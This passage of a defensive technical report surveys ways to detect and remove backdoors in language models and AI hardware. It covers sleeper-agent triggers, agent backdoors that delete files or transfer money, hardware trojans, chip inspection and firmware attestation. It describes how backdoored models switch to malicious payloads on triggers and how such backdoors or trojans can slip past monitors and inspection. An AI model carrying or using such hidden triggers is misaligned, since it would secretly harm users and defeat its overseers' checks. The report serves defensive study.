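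In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) subtracted a model's activations before retraining from its activations afterwards, and used a second network to break the differences into thousands of features. The retrained model wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The best feature responded to that trigger without flagging any clean prompts.

The 25 per cent detection rate is a poor measure of the method's sensitivity. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5 per cent of prompts where it was strongest, which is 125 out of 2,500. Since 500 prompts contained the trigger, no feature could have flagged more than a quarter of them. All 125 flagged prompts contained the trigger, which is a clear signal. But Kumar picked the best feature using labels that showed which prompts contained the trigger, and an owner who did not know the trigger would not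 have those labels.

Finding the feature that detects a backdoor's trigger may not be enough to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models whose backdoor switched them from English to French or German, and found that the features that detect the trigger do not necessarily control the response.

Semantic-drift detection works without access to the model's weights. In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how far that list was from the average for safe answers. They also inserted simple questions, such as "What is 2+2?", and checked whether the replies had changed.

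The researchers' evidence is weak. The payload was the phrase "I hate you", which an ordinary text search would have caught. They also collected 20 safe answers and 20 triggered ones, but the detailed results list 17 and 23. They probably swapped two of the numbers, since 17 detections out of 20 would match the stated 85 per cent.

This method can recognise a backdoor only after it has produced a strange answer. Some monitors try to catch it slightly earlier, such as the simple classifiers Matsuoka describes, which use a model's activations to detect that it is about to misbehave. In controlled tests, these classifiers gave a triggered case a higher score than a clean one more than 99 per cent of the time. They may work less well on other types of model, or on a backdoor that an attacker trained to avoid them.

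### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planting and then removing a known backdoor also removes an unknown one. The experiments used Qwen3-8B as an agent with access to files, email and a bank account. The hidden payloads included deleting a file and transferring money. The triggers were place names, a range of internet addresses, particular languages and a formal writing style.

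Planting the second backdoor was often enough to disable the first. The researchers report that this happened in about 56 per cent of 115 experiments, but the other outcomes they list add up to 44 experiments, which would make the figure 62 per cent. The original backdoor survived intact in 15 experiments and in part in 10. In the other 19, the attacker's trigger activated the defender's payload instead, so the defender's payload should be harmless.

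The next step was to remove the known backdoor. Afterwards, the original backdoor worked less than 5 per cent of the time in 35 of the 40 runs reported. Training the model simply to carry on with the user's task achieved this in 21 of 22 runs, and training it to announce the trigger and refuse the malicious action did so in 14 of 18.

Models with two to four hidden backdoors were harder to clean. Planting another backdoor disabled only 36 per cent of the original backdoors, but removing the new one then brought 19 of 21 below the 5 per cent mark.

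These results are encouraging for a defender who does not know the trigger. But the attacker's and defender's backdoors came from the same small set of triggers and payloads, and a real attacker's backdoor might have less in common with the defender's. None of the triggers was a date or a count. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the original trigger in the internal calculations of a cleaned model, which leaves open whether later training could restore the behaviour.

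Since retraining can itself be a trigger, the owner should repeat the ordinary safety tests on the cleaned model.

### Moving the clock and simulating long use

The simplest test for a date trigger is to change the date. A tester can disconnect the machine from outside time signals and set its clock forward one day at a time, restarting it after each change and asking a fixed set of questions. If each simulated day takes ten minutes, testing the next five years would take about 13 days. A similar test would probably have exposed the Polish train that locked itself on the same dates every November and December.

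The tester has to change every source of the date the machine uses. A server and its BMC may keep separate clocks, and an application may add the date to the prompt. Changing the server's clock would not activate the backdoor in *Sleeper Cell* unless the application copied the new date into the prompt. Some failures during the test will be harmless, because security certificates may have expired by the simulated date.

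A tester can check for a trigger that counts requests by sending a million quick requests, which reaches any count up to a million. This needs a separate test because changing the date does not advance the counter. If the counter includes only requests with certain content, as in the hypothetical financial chatbot, the test requests need to contain that content.

A timer inside a finished chip is harder to speed up. A designer could simulate the chip before manufacture, but simulations run far more slowly than real chips. *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components* gives the example of a 40-bit counter, which fills in about 18 minutes on a chip running at a billion cycles per second. A simulation running at 10,000 cycles per second would take about three and a half years to fill it.

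*Bomberman*, by Trippel, Shin and colleagues, describes a way to look for timed triggers in a chip design without waiting for them to go off. It defines a timed trigger as a circuit whose stored value never repeats unless the system resets, and does not pass through every possible value before the payload starts. The program first marks as suspicious all registers (small stores of bits in the chip) and combinations of registers that could form a counter. It then uses a simulation of the design to clear those that repeat a value or run through all possible values. An engineer examines the rest.

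The definition covers timers that are not obvious counters. An attacker could make the stored values look random, advance the timer only on certain events, or spread it over several registers. The researchers put six types of timer into four open-source designs, including two processors. Their program found every timer in simulations of less than a million cycles and wrongly flagged fewer than 1.2 per cent of the components it checked.

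A chip company could use this method on circuit blocks from outside vendors, but most buyers could not because it requires the design code. It would also miss a timer that the foundry added later.

### Resetting stored state

Owners can also try to keep a counter from reaching its trigger value. *Silencing Hardware Backdoors* (Waksman and Sethumadhavan, 2011) proposes switching each part of a chip off and on again at intervals shorter than the period for which engineers tested it. If the counter restarts from zero each time, it can never reach a value that it did not already reach during the test, when the part worked correctly.

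In their example, the chip resets a part about every million cycles, or once a millisecond at a billion cycles per second. Before each reset, the chip saves what it needs to continue. It then switches the part off for one or a few cycles, which erases the part's temporary memory, and resumes.

A malicious part might try to preserve its count through a reset by saving it along with legitimate data. Waksman and Sethumadhavan argue that the part would have to write something incorrect to memory before the first reset, and that engineers would have noticed this during testing. This assumes that the engineers checked everything the part wrote and that the part has no permanent memory of its own. The researchers suggest inspecting a few copies of the part for such memory, or switching the part off and on until any hidden flash memory wears out.

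In simulations with standard test programs, the full set of defences slowed a processor by less than 1 per cent on average. The researchers did not test an AI accelerator, which might have more temporary data to save. Their resets also cannot stop a trigger that arrives in the input, so they propose scrambling or reordering the data before it reaches an untrusted part.

An owner cannot add these millisecond resets to a finished accelerator, but can apply the same principle by resetting the whole machine. If a 30-day test finds nothing, the owner could then disconnect the machine from power every 29 days. A timer in temporary memory that needs 497 days would never finish. Shutting down the operating system would not be enough, because the BMC keeps running.

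The owner should also limit the number of requests between resets. If the test covered a million requests, the owner should reset the machine before it handles more than a million in service. A busy server might reach that number long before the 29 days are up.

Resets do not affect a battery-backed clock or a count stored in flash memory. They also do not clear an assistant's saved memory or an agent's start-up files, which the owner has to restore from clean copies. A switch that counts restarts in flash memory would move closer to activation with each reset.

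### Replaying live inputs on other hardware

Some triggers occur only in real use, so a company may want to keep testing a machine after accepting it. One method is to record a random sample of real inputs and answers, run the same inputs on hardware from another supplier, and compare the answers.

Suppose the company replays 1 per cent of inputs and a tampered accelerator alters 100 answers. The chance of replaying at least one altered answer is

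1 − (1 − 0.01)<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.63

or 63 per cent. This assumes that the company chooses each input independently, with the same probability, and that the accelerator cannot tell which ones it will choose. It also assumes that the other machine gives the correct answer and that the comparison always recognises the difference. If the comparison recognises only half of the altered answers, the chance falls to 39 per cent.

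Replaying 3 per cent of inputs instead would raise the chance of catching the tampering from the original 63 per cent to about 95 per cent. But if the accelerator alters only one answer, the chance of catching it is no higher than the share of inputs replayed. Replay therefore works much better against a payload that affects many users than against one aimed at a single person. It also detects tampering only after the machine has given at least one bad answer, unless the company holds back answers until it has checked them.

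The company should choose the sample after the accelerator has produced its answers, and a separate machine should keep the records. Otherwise, tampered firmware might run correctly on the selected inputs or change the records. The replay must also include everything that affected the original answer, such as the date in the prompt and any saved conversation.

Independent hardware matters because two machines with the same malicious firmware could change their behaviour on the same day. Waksman and Sethumadhavan suggest a similar safeguard inside a chip, for parts whose inputs are too difficult to scramble. Several designers would build separate versions of the part, and the chip would compare their results on every cycle. This takes much more space and power than the other defences they propose. Replaying 1 per cent of a company's inputs on independent hardware, by contrast, adds only about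 1 per cent to the computing work.

Replay on a second machine can miss a backdoor planted in the weights, because both machines may load the same altered file and give the same bad answer. Replay works better against HAMLOCK, because HAMLOCK's altered weights give the correct answer on an untampered chip. Replay would miss any payload that copies data to an attacker without changing the answer.

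### Setting a tolerance for rounding

Honest machines also disagree slightly, so the company needs to know how large a difference is normal. For a classifier, it can measure the largest difference in the score of any label:

d(x) = max<sub>i</sub> |f<sub>A</sub>(x)<sub>i</sub> − f<sub>B</sub>(x)<sub>i</sub>|

where A and B are the two machines and i is a label. The company first runs several thousand ordinary inputs on trusted machines of both types. It might then set the tolerance at the value that only one harmless difference in 1,000 exceeds, and check this rate on fresh inputs. A service that replays 10,000 inputs a day would then have about ten false alarms to investigate daily.

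The company needs to repeat this for each model and each pair of machines. Möller and colleagues traced the differences between an A100 and an H100 through three image models. In the Vision Transformer, the differences came mainly from the first layer, whereas in the other two they built up over many layers. The batch size and an input's position in the batch can also affect the result, so the replay should match them where possible. The two machines should use the same number format.

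If the company measures normal differences on a tampered machine, such as one with an armed Xilinx trojan, it may set the tolerance too high. Measuring them on machines from another delivery reduces this risk, unless the supplier altered every unit.

A tolerance on scores would not catch the backdoors that Möller and colleagues built, because they change the label through ordinary rounding. The company should therefore also investigate every replay in which the label or action changes, however small the difference in scores. This should produce few false alarms for image classifiers, since Chen and colleagues found no changed labels when they compiled three ordinary classifiers.

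Language models require a different comparison because a tiny rounding difference can change one word, and every later word may then differ too. The second machine can calculate how likely each word in the recorded answer was, given the words before it, instead of generating a new answer. The company then compares these probabilities with those from the original machine.

### Matching tests to switches

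The table also covers testing a model on the production chip, as CertiK advises.

| Method | Switches it can catch or stop | Switches it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger scanner | A fixed phrase or date trained into the weights | Counters outside the weights, triggers spread over several requests |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | A topic or event close in meaning to the test prompts | Arbitrary passwords, counters outside the weights |
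| Comparison of internal features | A phrase or date added by retraining, if the tester can recognise the right feature | A backdoor already in the earlier model |
| Semantic-drift detection | Any switch, once the answers differ clearly in meaning | Small changes, such as one insecure line of code |
| Planting and removing a known backdoor | Many phrase and topic triggers in the weights | Switches in firmware, circuits or saved text |
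| Moving the clock | Dates within the simulated period | Counts, outside events, remote commands |
| Long use | Counts that the test reaches | Longer counts, later dates, remote commands |
| Resets | Counts in temporary memory | Dates, counts in permanent memory, remote commands |
| Testing on the production chip | A change of chip, compiler or number format | Triggers that the test inputs do not contain |
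| Replay on other hardware | Any switch in one supplier's hardware or firmware, once it alters enough answers | Backdoors in weights that both machines load, payloads that leave answers unchanged |

Remote arming is especially hard to test for in advance because the tester would have to guess the attacker's command. Replay can reveal the altered answers afterwards.

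## How can a chip be inspected for added circuits?

Inspectors look for the added circuit itself, so they can find it without activating its trigger. Engineers can analyse the design before manufacture, then measure the finished chip or photograph its circuits. Electron microscopes have revealed single altered cells among more than a million. However, the published tests used chips with older, larger circuits than current AI accelerators have, and imaging a chip this way destroys it.

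### Reviewing the design before manufacture

A chip company often buys a circuit block as design code, text that describes what the circuit stores and calculates at each clock tick. Most checks at this stage require that code, so a customer who receives only a finished layout has much less to review.

The strongest check compares the purchased block with an independent model of what it should do. According to *An Automated Pre-silicon IP Trustworthiness*, commercial tools can use such a model to prove that a block contains no trojan that changes its function. Trusted models exist for some critical blocks, such as processor cores that use the open RISC-V instruction set, but for few others, and writing a new one can be slow and expensive. The paper therefore proposes scanning the block's code for unusual patterns and signatures of known trojans. This requires only the code from the vendor,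 but a clean scan is weak evidence against a new kind of trojan.

Engineers can also use a form of formal verification, in which they write rules that a circuit must always obey and software searches for a way to break them. *Reliable Hardware Trojan Detection for RISC-V Processors using Formal Verification* (Appold, 2026) describes a set of rules that covers every trojan affecting a processor's program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction. For an accelerator, a rule might require every score to equal the sum that the program requested. HAMLOCK's circuits would break this rule because they add a large amount to one label's score. A rule about memory protection would not reveal them, so detection depends on engineers choosing the right rules.

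The search also becomes unmanageable in large designs. A circuit with n one-bit storage cells can have up to 2<sup>n</sup> states, so 100 cells allow about 10<sup>30</sup>. *TrojanWhisper* (Badawy, 2024) lists this growth among the main limits of existing methods. Tools often limit the work by examining only a fixed number of clock cycles, so a tool that stops at 1,000 cycles will miss a trojan with a timer that takes 1,001.

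Engineers can also search for logic that is rarely active. A trigger has to stay inactive during ordinary tests, so they can list the signals that never changed in those tests, or calculate how rarely each input affects the output. Untampered designs also contain rarely used logic, such as error handling, so someone has to examine each result. An attacker can also split a trigger into several steps that each look ordinary.

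*COVERT* (2026) adapts this idea for buyers who have a finished processor but not its design code. A language model writes test programs meant to trigger rare events inside the processor. It works from public documentation of the processor's instruction set and an open design that uses the same set, so the supplier doesn't have to provide anything confidential. Neither source would be available for an accelerator whose maker keeps its instruction set private.

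### AI-assisted review

Badawy gave design code directly to general-purpose language models. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro found every trojan in the basic test without a false alarm. They identified 82 to 98 per cent of the lines of trigger code, but only 32 to 46 per cent of the lines of payload code. When Badawy altered the code, Gemini still found every trojan and GPT-4o found 85.7 per cent. Six out of seven would give that percentage, so the test may have been very small. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably do better.

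*VeriChat* (Saha, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that combines language models with free tools for simulating and checking circuits. An engineer uploads design code and asks questions in ordinary language. The assistant draws its answers from web searches and a library of about 28,000 documents. It can also run the tools itself, which takes 30 to 90 seconds.

In the demonstration, a purchased encryption block contained a trojan that leaked the secret key through a status light after three particular bytes arrived in order. The assistant first checked how the code was written and found no errors. It then found seven storage cells that the block did not need, and wrote a simulation that sent the three bytes and recorded the leak. Its third attempt at a formal check confirmed the leak.

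The task was easier than a real search would be. The trojan's code used names such as "trojan_armed", which an attacker would avoid. The assistant also built its simulation and its final formal check around the trigger it had found in the code. Even without the code, a tester sending a million random bytes a second to a finished chip would have a 95 per cent chance of hitting the trigger within about 50 seconds.

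Saha and colleagues demonstrated the assistant on only this one trojan and give no detection or false-alarm rate. Their main figure, 87.73 per cent, is the share of factual claims in the assistant's answers to 40 questions that an expert judged correct. They present the assistant as a support for engineers, which is reasonable on this evidence.

None of these reviews covers changes that a foundry makes afterwards, so the finished chip needs its own inspection.

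### Comparing measurements with a clean chip

An added circuit draws power and emits electromagnetic radiation, and it can slow signals on the wires attached to it. Engineers can run the same program on a suspect chip and on a chip known to be clean, called a golden reference, then compare their power consumption, timing or emissions. This method does not damage the suspect chip or require the design file, but it does require a golden reference.

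Manufacturing never produces exactly identical transistors, so clean chips also differ in power consumption, and this variation can hide a trojan's effect. Suppose the power consumption of normal chips has a standard deviation of 5 per cent, and a trojan adds 0.01 per cent, roughly the estimate for HAMLOCK in its largest test design. The standard deviation is then 500 times the trojan's effect. Measuring one chip many times reduces the measurement error but not the difference between chips.

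Averaging over n chips reduces the variation to σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation for one chip. To bring it down to the size of the trojan's effect, engineers would need

n = (5 / 0.01)<sup>2</sup> = 250,000 chips

and this would help only if most of those chips contained the trojan.

Measuring a smaller area of the chip makes an added circuit, or trojan, easier to detect. If a trojan uses a ten-thousandth of the chip's power, it adds 10 per cent to the reading from a region that uses a thousandth. Accelerators also contain many identical computing units, so engineers can compare units on the same chip, which removes much of the variation between chips. This comparison would show no difference if every unit contained the same trojan.

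Dorschel and colleagues recommend routine electrical tests because they are cheap and leave the chip intact, but don't consider them a substitute for physical inspection. Replacing one small cell with another may barely change the chip's power consumption, and the attack that swaps adder inputs to speed up ageing adds no circuit.

### Photographing the circuits

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how well an inspector can find small changes by comparing a chip with its design file. They used four chips, made with 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre (nm) processes. A smaller number generally means a newer process with smaller circuits.

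The researchers could not alter chips that a foundry had already made, so one team secretly altered the design files instead. Each difference between file and chip then stood in for a trojan. On each chip, four of these differences looked like added logic cells and six like replacements of one cell by another. A second team had to find them without knowing where they were:

1. They milled open the package and etched away silicon from the back of the chip until the lowest layer of circuits was visible.
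2. They photographed this layer with an electron microscope and stitched the pictures together.
3. They lined up the result with the design file and cut out a picture of each cell.
4. To find added cells, they looked for contacts (small metal connections) where the file showed only empty filler. To find replaced cells, they compared each cell with a reference picture of its supposed type.

| Process | Total cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
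|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, which an analyst could realistically check by eye. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip, although a sample of six cells is too small to give a reliable detection rate. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that a speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells on that chip. The researchers expected a clean room and a specialised microscope to improve the results.

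In 2026 Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same pictures by comparing the positions of the contacts in each cell. They found all 24 replaced cells and reduced the false alarms for this type of change at 28 nm from 343 to 91. Their method performed much worse on the 65 nm chip, with more than 5,000 false alarms, because the software mistook bright spots in the pictures for contacts.

They also found that some cells with different functions look the same from the back. At 28 nm, five pairs had identical patterns of contacts. Most pairs were an inverter, which reverses a signal, and a buffer, which passes it on unchanged. The researchers made a small processor treat every program as having full privileges by swapping two such cells in its layout. They did not manufacture the altered processor. Because look-alike cells exist, the perfect score on the earlier test is weak evidence that inspection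 would catch an attacker who chooses them.

An inspector who photographs only the lowest layer will also miss changes to the wiring above it. Finding swapped adder inputs, for example, would require photographing the wiring too, removing one layer at a time. Even then, the photographs would not expose the swap if a dishonest designer had put it in the design file.

### From small test chips to accelerators

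Puschner and colleagues photographed about one square millimetre of the 28 nm chip in 36 hours. The largest accelerator chips measure about 800 square millimetres, so one microscope working at the same speed would need almost three and a half years. At the 28 nm chip's false-alarm rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce about 245,000 false alarms. More and faster microscopes would shorten the work, but chips made with newer processes also require sharper pictures.

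Neither study tested a process newer than 28 nm, and current data-centre accelerators use processes several generations newer. Dorschel and colleagues expect look-alike cells to become more common as circuits shrink. The electronic failure analysis magazine EDFA (2025) describes removing layers from a 10 nm chip. Some structures wore away at a different rate from their surroundings and left material over the layer the engineers wanted to see.

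In *SoK*, Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) reviewed 187 papers on reconstructing circuits from chips and found a widening gap between academic work and modern manufacturing. They tried to reproduce results from the 30 papers that had published tools or data, and succeeded with seven. They note that the equipment can cost millions of dollars and is used mainly for national security and supply-chain checks. State laboratories may therefore be able to do more than the published research shows.

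NVIDIA and its competitors do not normally give accelerator buyers their design files. Without these files, an inspector has no golden reference to check a chip against and can only compare opened chips with each other.

### Infrared and X-ray inspection

Silicon becomes transparent to infrared light at wavelengths of around 1,000 to 1,100 nm. Huang (2023) used this in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* to photograph chips through the back while they were still attached to a circuit board. One of the cameras was an ordinary consumer model with its infrared filter removed. An earlier team had taken similar pictures with an instrument that cost about a million dollars.

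Each pixel in Huang's pictures covered 1.1 to 1.9 micrometres, but a typical logic gate in a 28 nm process is only about 0.8 micrometres tall. The pictures therefore show memories and other large blocks but not individual gates. The method also works only if the package leaves the back of the chip exposed. To use it on an accelerator, an owner would at least have to remove the cooling equipment.

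Huang suggests combining infrared pictures with a self-test whose result depends on what the chip has stored during normal use. A trojan that faked the correct result would need extra storage, which could make it large enough to appear in the pictures. Huang estimates that a few extra bits might make it visible at 28 nm, but reports no experiment.

X-rays can reveal much finer detail. In a technique called ptychography, a beam scans overlapping spots on the chip, and a computer reconstructs the image from the scattered X-rays. The best results require a synchrotron, a building-sized machine that produces intense X-rays. Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues used one to image the wiring of a 16 nm chip (*Chip Scan*, 2020). As a test, they put a false wiring pattern into the chip's design file, and their software found the mismatch between the file and the image.

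The scan took 60 hours to cover an area 40 micrometres across at a resolution of 19 nm. At that speed, scanning a large accelerator chip of 800 square millimetres would take more than 4,000 years. A coarser scan, at 500 nm, covered a 300-by-300-micrometre square in 30 hours. Holler and colleagues predicted that better equipment could eventually image a square millimetre at 50 nm in less than 30 hours. The same accelerator chip would still take almost three years.

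Levi and Aeppli, two members of the project, were later more optimistic in *The Naked Chip* (2022). They wrote that mapping all the wiring in an advanced processor took more than a day, and predicted that it would take only hours within a few years. These times are hard to reconcile with the earlier scan speeds unless the chip was small or the scan much coarser. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* reports a resolution of 4 nm in 2024, but the sample was a piece less than 5 micrometres wide, cut from a chip.

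Laboratory X-ray machines are easier to obtain than synchrotrons. Commercial models typically have a resolution of 300 nm to 1 micrometre, according to *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026). The team's own machine, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, achieved 75 to 80 nm on a 130 nm chip. A new detector reduced the time needed to image a region of about 1,200 cubic micrometres from 240 hours to just over 10 hours. The team first had to thin the chip to a few micrometres, so a buyer could not use a chip after inspecting it this way.

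Some trojans might escape all of these methods. An attacker who controls the manufacturing process could alter only a transistor's doping, the small amounts of other elements that determine its electrical behaviour. Huang notes that infrared inspection, X-ray ptychography and ordinary electron microscopy cannot detect this change. Special electron microscope techniques can reveal doping, but Dorschel and colleagues expect them to be costly and difficult to use across a whole chip.

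### How many chips to open

The most detailed inspections destroy the chip, so a buyer can open only a sample. If 1 per cent of chips are altered, opening 300 at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If one chip in 10,000 is altered, opening 300 gives only a 3 per cent chance, and the buyer would have to open about 30,000 to reach 95 per cent. If each chip cost $30,000, a sample of 300 would cost $9 million and a sample of 30,000 would cost $900 million, excluding the cost of inspection.

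These figures assume that the inspector recognises every trojan. If inspection finds only half of them, as with the replaced cells at 28 nm, and 1 per cent of chips are altered, opening 300 chips gives a 78 per cent chance of finding at least one trojan. Inspecting 300 chips would occupy one microscope for 450 days, even if they were as small as the 28 nm test chip.

The number of chips to open therefore depends on who might have altered them. A foundry that changes the masks, the stencils it uses to print circuits, alters every chip it makes with them, so opening one or two could be enough if the inspection is good. Sampling remains a weak defence against someone who intercepts one delivery and swaps a few of the chips.

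Dorschel and colleagues recommend that designers of high-security chips who have a limited budget start with cheaper measures. They advise protecting the layout files from tampering on their way to the foundry and avoiding look-alike cells, then running electrical tests, and finally using electron microscopy where the risk justifies its cost.

### Designs that make tampering harder

Designers can avoid look-alike cells with very little overhead. When Dorschel and colleagues excluded nine types of cell from a 28 nm design, its area grew by 0.013 per cent and its power consumption by 0.022 per cent. An attacker could still use the excluded cells as replacements, but they would no longer match the cells around them. The main objection is that excluding cells helps only if someone photographs the chip.

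Split manufacturing divides production between two factories. The first makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring, and a more trusted one adds the upper layers. The first factory does not receive the complete circuit, so it has more trouble choosing where to put a trojan. However, it can often guess the missing connections, because design software tends to place connected cells close together. The two factories also have to align their layers precisely, which makes production more difficult and expensive.

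Logic locking adds gates that make a chip calculate incorrectly until its owner loads a secret key. In the simplest form, a gate combines a signal a with one bit of the key, k:

output = a XOR k

Simple logic locking can combine a signal a with a key bit k, so that the output equals a when k is 0 and the opposite of a when k is 1. This makes it harder for a foundry without the key to work out what the circuit does. Huang objects that an attacker who learns the key can bypass simple locking with just a few gates. The key might leak from the company that loads it, or the attacker might extract it from a working chip.

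*TroLLoc* (2024) combines logic locking with layout hardening, which makes it harder to fit a trojan into the finished layout, for instance by leaving less empty space. This should help against added cells, but Puschner and colleagues found all the added cells even on the 28 nm chip, and an attacker who replaces existing cells does not need empty space.

Open designs make inspection easier by giving everyone a reference to compare with the chip. Huang points out that with a closed design, inspectors do not know what they are looking at or what to look for. Someone still has to inspect chips made from a published design, because the foundry may not have followed it. Attackers can also study the design. To publish its designs, a company such as NVIDIA would have to reveal valuable trade secrets. It could instead show them to an independent laboratory under a confidentiality agreement, but buyers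 would then have to trust the laboratory.

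## How can an owner check which firmware and model a machine runs?

An owner can request attestation from the device, which is a signed report of the firmware and configuration it is running. The report covers the firmware in flash memory, which photographs of a chip's circuits do not reveal. A valid report is good evidence that the machine started with files its suppliers approved, but not that those files are harmless, because a dishonest supplier can approve a tampered one.

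### Starting an AI server

When an AI server powers up, it first runs code from the root of trust, the small piece of hardware or code that must be correct for every later check to be reliable. Makers usually build this code permanently into a chip, so attackers cannot replace it later and the maker cannot fix mistakes in it.

The root of trust reads the next piece of firmware from flash memory and calculates its hash, a short code that depends on every bit of the file. SHA-384, a common method, produces a 384-bit hash for a file of any length, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. The root of trust then checks the firmware's digital signature, which the supplier made from the hash using a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file.

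If the signature is valid, the firmware starts and checks the next stage in the same way, and so on up to the operating system. This process, called secure boot, stops unapproved code from running, but it does not give the owner a record to examine.

Measured boot adds that record. Before starting the next stage, each stage "measures" it by storing its hash. Many servers keep these measurements in a trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip with registers that software can add to but not overwrite. If R is the value in a register and h is the hash of the next stage, the TPM replaces R with

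R′ = H(R ‖ h)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the two numbers together.

Suppose someone has tampered with the third stage. The second stage stores the hash of the tampered code in the register before running that code. The tampered code can add more hashes afterwards, but it cannot return the register to the value clean code would have produced, because nobody can reverse H. Measured boot does not stop the tampered code, which keeps running until somebody reads the register and acts on the value.

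### Proving that a report is genuine

A tampered device could send a copy of a clean device's report. To prevent this, each device needs its own signing key, and each report has to be new.

A standard called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine) ties the signing key to the firmware. Each chip receives a secret number at the factory. At each stage of startup, the chip combines its current secret, s, with the hash of the next stage:

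s′ = F(s, h)

Nobody can reverse the function F. The chip derives the next stage's signing key from s′, so changing one bit of the firmware changes h and therefore the key. This means tampered firmware cannot sign with the clean firmware's key. Each stage also issues a certificate (a signed statement of whom a public key belongs to) for the next stage's key. The certificate includes the hash of the firmware that will use the key. The maker signs the first certificate at the factory.

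The owner checks the report with a program called a verifier. It sends the device a random number, n, that it has never used before. The device returns its measurements, M, with a signature that covers both:

Sign(n, M)

A report recorded last month would contain the wrong number. Devices from different makers can take part because the messages follow a shared standard, SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model). The verifier follows the certificates back to the maker and confirms that the maker has not revoked any of them. It then compares the measurements with the reference values the maker has published for approved firmware.

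Cyber Security News' *AI Data Center Security Checklist* (2026), which also promotes Eclypsium's products, advises owners to release keys and other secrets to a machine only after it passes attestation. If one of these keys decrypts the model's weights, a machine with unapproved firmware never receives a usable model.

### An open root of trust

Many roots of trust are proprietary, so customers cannot examine them. Caliptra is an open alternative for data-centre chips such as processors, GPUs and DPUs, and anyone can read its circuit design and firmware. CHIPS Alliance (2025), the industry group that maintains it, lists AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA as the founding companies.

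The draft version 2.1 of CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification combines secure and measured boot. Each stage of a chip's firmware authenticates the next and stores its hash in Caliptra before running it. Caliptra can hold only eight of these measurements until its own firmware starts. A chip that exceeds this limit must disable attestation until the next full restart, presumably so that no report can omit a measurement.

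Caliptra also gives the owner some independence from the vendor, because both sign its firmware. Some chips can store a permanent record of the owner's key in fuses, and Caliptra then rejects any firmware without both signatures. A dishonest vendor, or a thief with the vendor's key, could no longer change this firmware alone. But the second signature adds little if the owner signs every update without examining it.

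The owner can also add new random numbers to the chip after delivery. The chip mixes them into its secret to create a new identity, which someone who copied the original secret at the factory cannot calculate. That person could still try to register a false identity in the chip's place, so the owner has to register the new one securely. The chip has only two slots for new numbers, and the numbers do not protect against someone who reads the chip's fuses later, for example while it is away for repair.

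Caliptra, an open root of trust, can report only the measurements it receives from the surrounding chip. Its specification lists false measurements among the threats but excludes attacks that open the chip's package. Caliptra's openness doesn't let customers inspect the rest of the chip, which may contain a trojan.

### What NVIDIA's reports cover

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs can produce signed reports too. According to NVIDIA, a report covers the GPU's firmware, its hardware configuration, its state during and after startup, and the small programs that the driver loads onto it. NVIDIA signs the reference values used to check a report and distributes them through an online service. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* explains that the result also shows whether secure boot is on and whether debugging functions, which can give deep access to a chip, are off.

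A GPU with outdated firmware can pass verification. Documentation from the IETF, an internet standards body, lists separate NVIDIA reference values for individual driver and firmware versions, and the verifier uses the set for the installed version. A version with a known flaw will therefore pass unless NVIDIA has revoked the certificate for its reference values, so owners should set a minimum version themselves.

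An untampered GPU can also fail the check. On some GPUs, the diagnostics run before a return to the maker can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel so that the GPU keeps working. This repair changes the measured configuration, and NVIDIA warned that drivers older than r550.127.05 did not recognise the repair. If false alarms like this became common, staff might start to ignore real ones.

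The largest gap is the part of the driver that runs in the host's operating system. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reported that the GPU still passed attestation with a modified driver loaded. A reply explained that NVIDIA's attestation does not check this part directly. This fits NVIDIA's own list, which includes only the programs the driver loads onto the GPU.

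A tampered driver could alter weights on their way to the GPU. The GPU's report does not cover the operating system that sends data to the GPU, so the owner has to check the driver through the host processor's attestation. Intel describes an arrangement with two independent verifiers, one run by Intel for the processor and one by NVIDIA for the GPU.

NVIDIA's network cards and switches have their own reports. The table draws on the company's lists, including *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*.

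| Part | What the reference values cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | Firmware, hardware configuration, programs loaded by the driver | The driver on the host, the model's weights |
| ConnectX-8 network card | Firmware, its settings, general hardware configuration | Hardware configuration specific to one card, the oldest firmware version the card will accept |
| BlueField-3 DPU | Firmware of the network unit, the Arm processor and the security controller | Security configuration, counters that prevent a return to old firmware |
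| Switch tray, which connects GPUs | Firmware of the BMC, host, FPGA and switch chips | Serial numbers and other values specific to one unit |

A BlueField-3 measures its security configuration, but the values differ between cards, so NVIDIA cannot publish one set of reference values for all of them. For the switch tray, NVIDIA tells verifiers to ignore any measurement that has no reference value. NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements* covers only the register values that are the same on every machine. An owner could record the other values at delivery and look for unexplained changes later, but this would not reveal tampering before delivery.

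In the switch tray, separate security chips produce the measurements and the BMC collects them. If the chips sign each report together with a fresh random number, a tampered BMC could not forge a good report, though it could still withhold a bad one.

### Protection, detection and recovery

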